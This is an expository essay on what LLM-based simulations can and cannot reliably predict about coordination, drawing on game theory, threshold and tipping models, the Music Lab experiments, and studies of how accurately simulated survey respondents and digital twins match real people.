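# What automated social science can and cannot reliably discover about coordination

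## Coordination problems and the attempt to automate their study

A coordination problem arises when each party's best action depends on what the others do and more than one stable outcome is possible. Drivers choosing a side of the road face one, and so do traders who need a common currency. Economists and philosophers study these problems with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. They also use laboratory experiments in which volunteers play small games for money. In recent years, some researchers have tried to automate part of this work, mainly with large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that answer prompts in natural language. In this automated social science, LLMs fill in questionnaires, play the games and sometimes choose which experiment to run.

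### Three games with more than one answer

Two friends, A and B, want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants. Neither cares which one, but they cannot reach each other to agree on a choice. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). In the table, A picks the row and B picks the column. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, where a payoff is a number for how much the player values the result.

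| | B: Luigi's | B: Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of actions from which no party gains by changing its own action alone. We can find the equilibria by checking whether either player would gain by switching in each cell. If both friends are at Luigi's, a friend who leaves drops from 1 to 0, so that cell is an equilibrium. The cell with both at Fabio's is an equilibrium for the same reason. In the other two cells, either friend would gain by moving. There is also an equilibrium in which each friend chooses by tossing a private coin, and they miss each other half the time. The two equilibria in which the friends always meet have the same payoffs, so the payoffs give no reason to choose one over the other.

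The stag hunt adds risk. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) takes the story from Rousseau. Two hunters can each go after a hare, which either can catch alone, or a stag, which takes both. Skyrms values a hare at 3, a share of the stag at 4, and hunting stag alone at 0, so a hunter who chooses stag gets nothing if the other chooses hare.

| | B: stag | B: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
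| **A: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Both prefer the first, but they can easily end up in the second. Suppose A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is then 4*p* from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so A does better with stag only if *p* is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets *p* at one half, expects 2 from stag and sensibly hunts hare. Skyrms argues that rational players can reach the better outcome, but that they need some trust to do so.

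In the battle of the sexes game, two players want to meet, but A prefers to meet at Luigi's and B at Fabio's.

| | B: Luigi's | B: Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Again both matching cells are equilibria, but each favors one player. A third equilibrium is fair but leaves both players worse off than either of the other two. In it, A goes to Luigi's with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, so they meet only four times in nine. Each expects a payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 that either would get by giving in. If they can both see one coin toss and let it pick the restaurant, each expects 3/2. A traffic light coordinates drivers at a crossroads in the same way.

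The theory lists the equilibria of all these games, but when there are several, it does not by itself predict which will occur, as Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. The process that determines which one occurs is called equilibrium selection. People often coordinate on a focal point, an option they choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. What stands out depends on culture, history and habit, none of which appears in a payoff table. That leaves a gap for an empirical method to fill, and it is fair to ask whether an automated one can.

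### The public goods game

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not contributing, though all do better if all contribute. The usual laboratory version is the public goods game, and the standard rules are those of Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. Four players get 20 coins each. Without conferring, each decides how many to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whoever paid in. Every coin in the fund therefore returns 1.6/4 = 0.4 to each player, and this 0.4 is the marginal return. A player's payoff in one round is

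20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20 coins. If everyone contributes everything, the fund holds 80 and each player gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps all 20 coins while the other three still contribute everything, the fund holds 60 and pays 24 to each player, so the free rider has 44 and the contributors have 24. Compared with full contribution, the free rider gains 12 coins by defecting and the other three lose 8 each.

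Each coin a player contributes returns 0.4 coins to that player, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. This is true whatever the others do, so if players care only about money, each does best by contributing nothing, and the single round has one equilibrium, in which nobody contributes.

Strictly speaking, then, a single round is not a coordination problem, because it has only one equilibrium. Repetition changes this, as Skyrms shows with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If the game continues after each round with probability 0.6, it lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Skyrms compares two strategies, always defecting and "trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. Two trigger players earn 3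 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. Someone who always defects against a trigger player gets 4 once and 2 from then on, for a total of 7, while the trigger player gets 4. Two constant defectors earn 5 each. Each strategy is the best response to itself, so the repeated game is a stag hunt with different numbers. Whether a group keeps cooperating is largely a question of equilibrium selection, which is why public goods games take up so much of the research on coordination.

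### The tools

A simulated respondent is an LLM that a researcher prompts to answer a survey or experiment as a described person would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The researcher gives the model a few background characteristics, such as age, gender and education, and the text of a question or experimental condition. The model answers, and repeating this with many prompts produces a dataset that looks like survey results. For a "digital twin", the researcher supplies much more information about one real person. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,052 simulated people, each based on the transcript of a one- to two-hour interview. Such respondents answer alone, which is fine for studying opinions but a limitation for studying coordination.

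LLMs can simulate the players in a game. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, propose treating an LLM the way economists treat their imaginary rational agent, by giving it endowments, information and preferences, putting it in a scenario and seeing what it does. The input is the rules and any character the researcher adds, and the output is a choice. Horton and his colleagues tried this on simple games in which one player alone decides how to divide money. Agents told to care only about equity picked the equal outcome, and agents told to care about efficiency picked the largest total. Without any such instruction, some models chose efficiently and others tended to be selfish, so the result of a simulated game can depend on which model the researcher uses.

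An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many interacting agents. It takes in a population, a rule of behavior for each agent and a pattern of who meets whom, and it produces a group-level outcome over time. *LLM-Augmented Agent-Based Modelling for Social Simulations* (2024) says such simulations are used to understand or predict social systems, or to examine hypothetical ones. Skyrms describes a small example from his work with Robin Pemantle. Stag hunters and hare hunters start by meeting at random, return more often to partners with whom they did well, and occasionally copy whoever is doing best. If they change partners quickly and strategies slowly, stag hunting spreads. If pairing stays random, everyone probably ends up hunting hare. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly agents change partners relative to strategies, which the modeler has to set. In a generative agent-based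 model, an LLM makes the agents' decisions in place of written rules. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) lists one that simulates social media with a million agents.

Automation can also cover the earlier step of deciding what to study. The system in *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) needs only a phrase such as "two people bargaining over a mug". An LLM proposes an outcome (whether they strike a deal) and possible causes (the buyer's budget, the seller's lowest acceptable price, the seller's fondness for the mug). The system then creates agents who differ in these respects, lets them talk, questions them afterwards and fits a statistical model to estimate how much each cause matters among simulated people.

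A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports or actions into outcomes and payments. Automated mechanism design uses a computer to search for the mechanism that best serves a stated goal, given a model of how participants behave. In the public goods game, for example, the goal could be to maximize total earnings, and the rules could include a fine on every coin a player holds back. If players care only about money, any fine above 0.6 per coin makes full contribution the best choice, and the search will return a fine just above 0.6. If some players instead resent fines and contribute less out of spite, the model is wrong about them and the computed fine is not optimal for that group.

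### What it would mean to discover something reliably

"Discover" can mean at least four things here. A method can suggest a hypothesis, for instance that a minute of conversation before a stag hunt makes people more willing to hunt stag. It can predict the direction of that effect, or its size, say a rise from 40 to 65 percent of players hunting stag. It can also predict which equilibrium a particular group will reach. A method does any of these reliably if it gets the answer right in cases where the answer was not already available, and does so often enough that its users can estimate how often it fails.

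Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Manning and colleagues asked GPT-4, the LLM behind their system, to forecast the results of the system's own simulated experiments. It generally predicted the direction correctly, but its estimates of size were on average 13.2 times too large. Even a good estimate of size can lead to the wrong prediction about the equilibrium. Suppose a simulation predicts that 70 percent of a population will hunt stag in the first round, and the true figure is 80 percent. That would be a respectable forecast in survey research. But with the payoffs above, hunting stag is worth 2.8 when 70 percent of the population hunts stag and 3.2 when 80 percent does, while hunting hare is worth 3 in either case. Players who respond to what they see will therefore drift towards hare in the simulation and towards stag in reality.

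How much accuracy a study needs depends on its purpose. Confirmatory research derives a hypothesis from a theory and tests it, and readers expect statistical guarantees about the chance of error. Exploratory research searches through many possible hypotheses for ones worth testing. Errors matter more in confirmatory research because a false result enters the literature as a fact about people, while a bad exploratory lead wastes a follow-up study. Hullman and colleagues argue that simulations which merely resemble human data can serve many exploratory tasks but cannot support a confirmatory claim, because even small errors will bias the result if they line up with what is being studied. For example, a model that makes one party's supporters slightly too generous and the other's slightly too mean will produce a false political difference in generosity. David Broska, a Stanford sociology student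 who works on combining human and simulated data, told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that "your experiment needs to ground out in human data".

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for people, settings or times other than those studied. Experiments with human volunteers already have trouble with it, since students playing for small sums in a laboratory may not behave like fishermen sharing a lake. A simulated experiment requires an additional inference, from the model to the volunteers, before its results can be generalized from the volunteers to people like the fishermen.

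Contamination is the presence of a study's materials or results in a model's training data, which means the model may recall the result instead of predicting it. Horton and colleagues assume that LLMs have trained on most, if not all, published social science. Contamination is a particular worry for research on coordination because the field reuses its games with so little change. The 20 coins and 0.4 return used in 1999 reappear in an online replication by Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), *Conducting interactive experiments online*; a hormone study, *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*; and classroom material from CORE Econ. An LLM that plays this game as people do may only be recalling what it read about the game in training.

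One partial remedy is to keep a scenario's structure but change its details. Horton and colleagues took a well-known survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm and reran it in ten other languages and with different goods, places and events. Such checks are uncommon. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing LLMs with human subjects, only one of which had compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions for the same ones.

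### Who is hopeful and who is not

Anthis and colleagues think researchers can already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, and that the remaining obstacles, including poor generalization, are tractable. Horton and colleagues see simulated experiments as closer to economic theory than to data, and as a cheap way to find ideas that still need confirmation from real people. They disclose a financial interest in a company whose software runs such experiments.

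Crockett and Messeri (2025) warn in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* that simulated participants will lead scientists to believe their findings apply more widely than they do. A reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, accepts this criticism when LLMs replace participants, but not when they help researchers reach a wider range of real people. Crockett (2026) adds in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* that scientists who rely on these tools may mistake the questions the tools can handle for all the questions there are.

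That last objection seems the most awkward for the optimists. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that claims about people need human data, and the optimists fall back on saying that it is at least safe to use simulations to explore hypotheses. If Crockett is right, even this is not entirely safe, because a hypothesis that no simulation suggests never gets tested on people.

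## Why knowing individual preferences does not settle the group outcome

Much of the debate over simulated people is about whether an LLM can reproduce what individuals want and do. Even if it could do so perfectly, that would not be enough to predict what a group will do when each person's choice depends on other people's choices. Sociologists who study real people face the same difficulty.

### One threshold out of a hundred

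In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) looks at decisions with two options, such as joining a riot or staying out. Joining gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must already have joined before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. The threshold may have little to do with whether they think rioting is right.

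Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. To tell the two crowds apart, a survey would have to reach one particular person and measure that person's threshold exactly. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

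The calculation works for any crowd. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The riot stops growing when it reaches an equilibrium, a share of rioters *r* for which *F*(*r*) = *r*. There may be several equilibria, and a crowd that starts with no rioters stops at the lowest.

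The evenly spaced crowd may look contrived, so Granovetter also tries a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. He holds the average fixed and varies the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around it. As the standard deviation rises towards 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increases to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 just past 12.2. Working through the formula gives about four rioters at a standard deviation of 12 and almost everyone at 13. An estimate of a standard deviation of this size from a survey of 100 randomly chosen people would typically be off by about 0.9, so researchers could easily mistake one crowd for the other.

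Suppose the people in a simulation have the right average threshold, but their thresholds vary slightly too little, with a standard deviation of 12 instead of 13. The simulation is then nearly right about every individual, but its prediction for the group is about as wrong as it could be. Individual errors tend to cancel out in an opinion poll. In this case they may not, because each step starts from the result of the last one, so a small error about the few people who would act first affects everyone after them.

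Perfect measurement would not entirely solve the problem either. Suppose that exactly 1 percent of a city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculates that 37 percent of these crowds will contain nobody with threshold 0, so no riot starts. Another 14 percent will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so only that person riots. A forecaster who knew the city's thresholds exactly could therefore give only odds for any particular crowd. One city may also have a large riot and another none when their people are the same, and a researcher who attributes this to a difference between the cities will be wrong, because it happened by chance.

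### Preferences that people hide

People in Granovetter's crowd can see who is rioting, but Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, asks what happens when people conceal what they want. He defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference as the one they express to others. When the two differ, the person is engaging in "preference falsification".

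People in Kuran's model decide whether to publicly back the government or the opposition. They weigh the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves against the rewards and punishments they will get from others, which depend on how many people support each side. They ignore any effect on who governs, since one person's support makes almost no difference. Their choice therefore depends on what they privately want and on how many others they expect to support the opposition.

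In one of Kuran's examples, public support for the opposition can settle at zero or at 80 percent, with a dividing line at 50. If people expect 45 percent to support the opposition, fewer than that actually do, so people lower their expectations and support falls to zero. If they expect 55 percent, support climbs to 80. Private preferences are the same in both cases, so a survey of private opinion would give the same results even if everyone answered honestly. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher also has to ask people what they expect others to do. In another example, a fifth of the population wants the opposition's program in full and nobody admits it. In Kuran's model, growing discontent can make a revolution possible, but it cannot start one without a change in expectations or in the rewards for taking sides.

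Kuran's main historical case is Iran, where people with excellent information and a great deal to lose by being wrong failed to foresee the Shah's fall. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the movement against him, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa expired.

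The history fits the theory but is not a strong test of it. Some of the evidence that Iranians had been hiding their views comes from what they said after the revolution, when, as Kuran points out, people have good reason to backdate their opposition. He also proposes a measure of "revolutionary potential", which is the size of the possible jump in opposition support minus the change in expectations needed to set it off (0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the example above). But calculating it requires knowing the private preferences that people are hiding. LLMs have no obvious advantage here, because they learn from text, much of which people wrote for others to read, so they may well reproduce public preferences better than private ones.

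### Eight copies of the same market

Researchers cannot rerun the Iranian revolution to see how often the Shah falls, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts could rerun a music market, as they describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, Music Lab, visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars and download the ones they wanted. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults. To check that the bands were unknown, the researchers showed the list to a student radio DJ and a music editor, who recognized none of them.

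A fifth of the visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds". Visitors to a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and downloads in one world did not affect the counts in another. The researchers measured each song's quality by its popularity in the group without counts, where nobody knew what others had chosen.

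The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the group that saw no download counts. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

Salganik and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much a song's share of downloads differed between worlds. Chance alone would produce some difference, since in the first experiment a world had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. To measure how much, they split the group without counts into random halves, each about the size of a world, and compared the halves, repeating this 1,000 times. In both experiments the worlds differed from each other significantly more than the halves did, and the differences between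 worlds were larger in the second experiment. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, in all eight worlds than in the group without counts.

Quality still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never became big hits, but Salganik and colleagues found that "almost any other result is possible". Songs of middling quality moved around the most in the rankings.

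A forecaster, human or automated, who knew everything about the songs and the listeners would have to make the same forecast for all eight worlds, because the songs were the same and random assignment made the listeners interchangeable. The worlds turned out differently, so that forecast would be wrong about at least some of them. Salganik and colleagues conclude that such markets have limits on prediction that no amount of skill or information can remove. That seems slightly too strong, because someone who saw the first hundred downloads in a world could presumably make a better guess about the rest, but it does hold for forecasts made before a world starts.

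The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within them. Visitors were not randomly assigned to the first or second experiment, and 36 percent were female in the first compared with 74 percent in the second. A sorted list also puts popular songs where people look first, so some of the extra effect may come from convenience. Choosing a song is also not quite a coordination problem, since nobody in Music Lab gained anything by matching other people's choices. But if a weak hint about strangers' tastes can lead identical groups to different outcomes, groups whose members do gain by matching should diverge at least as easily when the payoffs favor no option. The hint need not be true. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment in which visitors saw an inverted popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

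### What remains predictable

A forecaster could not have named the most downloaded song in a ninth Music Lab world, but could still have predicted that downloads would be more unequal than when people chose alone, and that the best songs would not finish at the bottom. A forecaster could also predict what proportion of crowds in Granovetter's city would not grow into riots.

Some groups are also much easier to predict than others. Granovetter reports simulations in which people give more weight to their friends' actions than to strangers'. The evenly spaced crowd, in which everyone would otherwise riot, now most often produced a single rioter. The altered crowd, which would otherwise stop at one, rarely got beyond five or ten. The altered crowd's outcome is therefore fairly safe to predict, while the evenly spaced crowd's depends on details that no survey would capture.

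A sensible use of automated simulation is therefore to run a simulated population hundreds of times with small changes and report how often the result changes. Experimenters can rarely do this with human groups. But the range of results is only useful if it resembles the range among real groups, and there is no particular reason to expect that of random variation between LLM runs. Contamination is also a risk, as Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) warn in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*. A simulated crowd may produce a bandwagon effect because the model's training data described it.

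There is some evidence that threshold models can predict what real groups do if the measurements are good enough. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who had data on the month when each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many predictions were close to 100 percent accurate. But Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period studied, so Dozier was not really forecasting.

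Laboratory evidence is stronger. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,020 people in 54 "societies", most of them with 20 members. In each round, randomly paired players each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one and at random, players began to earn more from green. But paired players who chose different colors both paid a penalty, which was larger for the player whose color was rarer. People who moved to green early therefore paid the most, and a society could get stuck on blue even after everyone preferred green.

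The model predicts when a society will tip, meaning that enough people have moved for the rest to follow quickly. Let *b* be the benefit of choosing the color one now prefers, *p* the largest possible penalty and *q* the share of players choosing green. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other color. A green player then meets a blue one with probability 1 − *q* and pays *p*(1 − *q*), so the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)². For a blue player it is *pq*². The difference is *p*(1 − 2*q*), and green is the better choice once *b* is larger than that, which happens when

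*q* > 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

The right-hand side is the tipping threshold. If the benefit is 14 percent of the maximum penalty, the threshold is 43 percent of the society. If the benefit is 40 percent, the threshold drops to 30 percent. Players who believe their own move will speed up the change are willing to move earlier, and the model assumes that the strength of this belief follows a bell curve across people. Using plausible values for this belief, Andreoni and colleagues predicted that societies with a threshold below 35 percent would always tip, and that the chance of tipping would fall quickly to zero above that. The model's predictions were correct for 96 percent of the societies.

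So the effect of payoffs on tipping is predictable, at least here. Expectations matter too, as Kuran's theory implies. *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021), a commentary on the experiment, describes the versions that kept the payoffs fixed and changed what players knew. Telling players how preferences were shifting made tipping more likely, and so did polling them and publishing the result. Immediately showing players each other's choices did not help, apparently because it drew attention to how many people were still choosing blue. In another version, the experimenters rewarded players who started a successful change, and half of the groups tipped and the rest stayed with blue.

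The 96 percent figure needs careful interpretation because Andreoni and colleagues set the benefits and penalties themselves and told all the players how and how fast preferences would change. They shared this information to rule out the ignorance of other people's views that makes Kuran's revolutions surprising. They also set thresholds of 23, 30 and 43 percent, none very close to the predicted cutoff of 35 percent, where small errors would matter most. When players could choose the penalties, they set them too high and stayed with blue, so a forecaster outside the laboratory would often have to predict the penalty before predicting the tipping point.

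Even with good measurements, there may not be a tipping point to find. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) presents a model in which a committed minority nearly always wins eventually, and the useful prediction is how long it takes. Efferson describes the opposite case, a population that may never tip because it is divided into two camps that each identify with their own behavior, as some people did with wearing or refusing masks during the pandemic. If one camp values its behavior because the other rejects it, a campaign that wins over the first will probably make the second more stubborn.

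## Simulated survey respondents

To predict whether a crowd will act, a researcher needs to know people's thresholds and what they expect of each other. Researchers usually find this out by asking people, but that is getting harder. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, estimate that only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and text messages. An LLM can fill in as many questionnaires as the researcher can pay for, so it matters whether its answers resemble real people's.

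### From a demographic sketch to a digital twin

The current wave of work started with Argyle and co-authors in 2023. They wrote short backstories from the demographic details of real respondents to a long-running survey of American voters, gave these to GPT-3, an early LLM, and compared its answers with the respondents' own. They called this "silicon sampling". In their hardest test, they gave the model 11 of a person's answers and asked for the twelfth. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that even in this test, Argyle and co-authors compared only the overall pattern of answers and did not check whether the model had predicted each person's answer correctly.

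The basic procedure has changed little since. In one prompt from *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) tell the model to adopt the persona of a 39-year-old Hispanic man in Florida with some college education and a middling income, a moderate who leans Republican and voted for Donald Trump in 2024. A question and a list of possible answers follow. The researchers wrote a persona like this for each of 2,000 real respondents and put each question to the model separately, so it could not see how the same persona had answered the previous one.

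Park, Zou and colleagues built the 1,052 digital twins mentioned earlier for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI voice interviewer asked each participant for their life story and their views on current issues, which produced about 6,500 words per person. To simulate someone, the researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt and tell the model to imitate that person. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a standard American survey of attitudes, and the researchers sometimes add those answers to the prompt, leaving out the ones they want to predict. Toubia and colleagues built the twins in *Twin-2K-500* (2025) from a survey instead of an interview. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences.

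### What "85 percent as accurate" is measured against

Early reports of Park's work said that the twins were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. Hullman and colleagues explain that this figure adjusts for people's inconsistency in their own answers. Park and colleagues had participants retake the survey two weeks later, then divided the rate at which each twin matched its participant's first answers by the rate at which the participant matched them.

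The current version of the paper uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In that version, participants repeated 79.5 percent of their answers, and the last column of the table shows each accuracy figure divided by that percentage.

| Method of predicting a GSS answer | Correct | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
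| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A method that uses no information about the individual therefore scores 75 percent. Using the interview closes half the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency, and using the interview and survey together closes two thirds of it. Demographics, which most simulation studies rely on, add almost nothing. The twins of Toubia and colleagues were right 71.7 percent of the time, or 88 percent of the retest figure. The same caution applies to these results.

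The choice of correlation can also make a twin look more accurate than it is. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) points out that Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by knowing which statements most people agree with. Social scientists more often want to know which people are more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product, and that requires a correlation across people for each question. On that measure the twins did better than demographic personas, but the correlation was only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

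### Population averages and subgroups

If a simulation's mistakes about individuals were random, they would cancel out and its averages would still be right. Bisbee and co-authors tested this in 2024 and found that LLM averages came close to those of a real survey. But the answers varied too little, the links between people's characteristics and their opinions were wrong, and the results could change when the developer updated the model. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026), Shor, Kennedy and Austin complain that later researchers have generally cited that study as a success for simulation.

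Some of the most detailed recent tests come from Verasight, the polling firm that published both reports by Morris and his co-authors. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulations failing. In January 2026 Morris and Leff compared GPT-5.2's answers with those of 2,000 people on 52 questions from outside researchers. The simulated percentage choosing an answer was off by an average of 14.5 points overall, 12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care. Morris and Leff excluded questions that allowed several answers from these figures because the model did so badly on them. Forty percent of people chose one option that the model never picked.

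In June, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulation they could. They drew 1,000 agents from census records, used statistical models to give each one a party, an ideology and a past vote, and had GPT-5.4 estimate the probability of each answer. The average error on 16 mostly political questions fell to 6.6 points. The error was 2.1 points on Trump's approval rating, close to what they would expect from repeating a real poll of that size, but 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which happened after GPT-5.4's training. Using 5,000 agents instead of 500 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces only chance errors and these errors came from the model.

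The good averages also hid larger errors within groups. The June simulation was off by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Shor and colleagues found the same problem using 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of over 17,000 Americans. Gemini 3 Flash's median error was 6.7 points for the whole population, one of the best results, but 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. The errors for different groups must have offset each other to produce such a good average. The paper is an unfinished draft (its abstract mentions 18 models, but its tables list more), so its details may change.

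This matters for coordination because the people who would act first usually belong to a particular group. A simulation that correctly estimates national support for a boycott but assigns the supporters to the wrong party will misidentify who has to persuade whom.

Outside the United States, the evidence is mixed. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, report accuracy above 90 percent on some questions about trust in Chilean institutions, but much lower accuracy on other questions. High accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many people gave the most common answer. If 90 percent of people gave it, guessing that answer every time would be 90 percent accurate. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tests simulated respondents against the European Social Survey. A simple regional average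 from existing survey data came closer to each country's true average than the simulation did, and the simulation recovered almost nothing about individuals.

### Individuals and the links between their beliefs

Ku and colleagues ran a harder test of individual prediction, using a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three LLMs each respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, along with the overall distribution of answers in the population, and asked the LLMs to predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. The best LLM was right 52 percent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer was right 47 percent of the time, and a conventional statistical model trained on about 960 other respondents was right 58 percent of the time.

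That average is respectable for an LLM with no training on Taiwanese respondents, but accuracy varied widely between questions. The LLMs were right 67 percent of the time about which party a person thought would best improve welfare. They were right only 23 percent of the time about where a person stood on independence or unification with China, compared with 56 percent for the statistical model. That question has an 11-point scale, which makes exact answers harder, but the statistical model was tested on the same scale. The question is also the main dividing line in Taiwanese politics. Americans' policy views seem easier to predict. The best model in the draft by Shor and colleagues was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for guessing the majority position.

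*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) helps to explain these results. It compared the answers of 14,000 simulated Europeans, each based on the characteristics of one real respondent, with that respondent's own answers to 15 attitude questions. It also estimated the average answer for people with the same characteristics. The simulated answers correlated more strongly with this average (0.59 for one model and 0.55 for the other) than the real people's answers did (0.44). The models gave roughly the answer that is typical of people who fit the description. Real people who fit the same description differ from one another, and repeated runs of the model produced only 12 percent as much variation as there was among them.

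Simulated respondents' attitudes are also more strongly correlated with one another than real people's are. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 LLMs with the 2024 GSS on 52 attitude questions. A single underlying dimension, which in American politics is roughly a scale from left to right, explained substantially more of the variation in answers among simulated respondents than among real ones. The simulated answers also lacked the weaker patterns that cut across this main division. In Park and colleagues' sample, one dimension accounted for 14 percent of the variation among real people, 43 percent among twins built from demographics and 24 percent among twins built from interviews and surveys.

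Those weaker patterns often make cooperation between opponents possible. Two neighbors who vote for different parties may both want a cleaner river. If simulated voters' opinions all follow from their party, the simulated population will contain too few such pairs, and broad coalitions will tend to look less likely than they are.

### Experimental effects

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and compare their answers. The difference in answers is the treatment effect. An LLM could be wrong about everyone's opinions and still right about how a change in the text would shift them, since its errors for the two groups might cancel when one group's answers are subtracted from the other's.

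Simulations have done best at standing in for survey respondents. Hewitt and co-authors simulated 70 experiments that researchers had registered in advance and run on representative samples of Americans. Anthis and colleagues report that GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, so contamination does not explain the result. GPT-4 also matched or beat human forecasters. But it did poorly on field experiments, which take place in everyday settings, and on predicting how effects differ between groups such as men and women.

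Cui and co-authors used GPT-4 to simulate 156 experiments from psychology and management. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of their main effects, but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. According to Hullman and colleagues, the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was about 0.5, well below Hewitt's figure.

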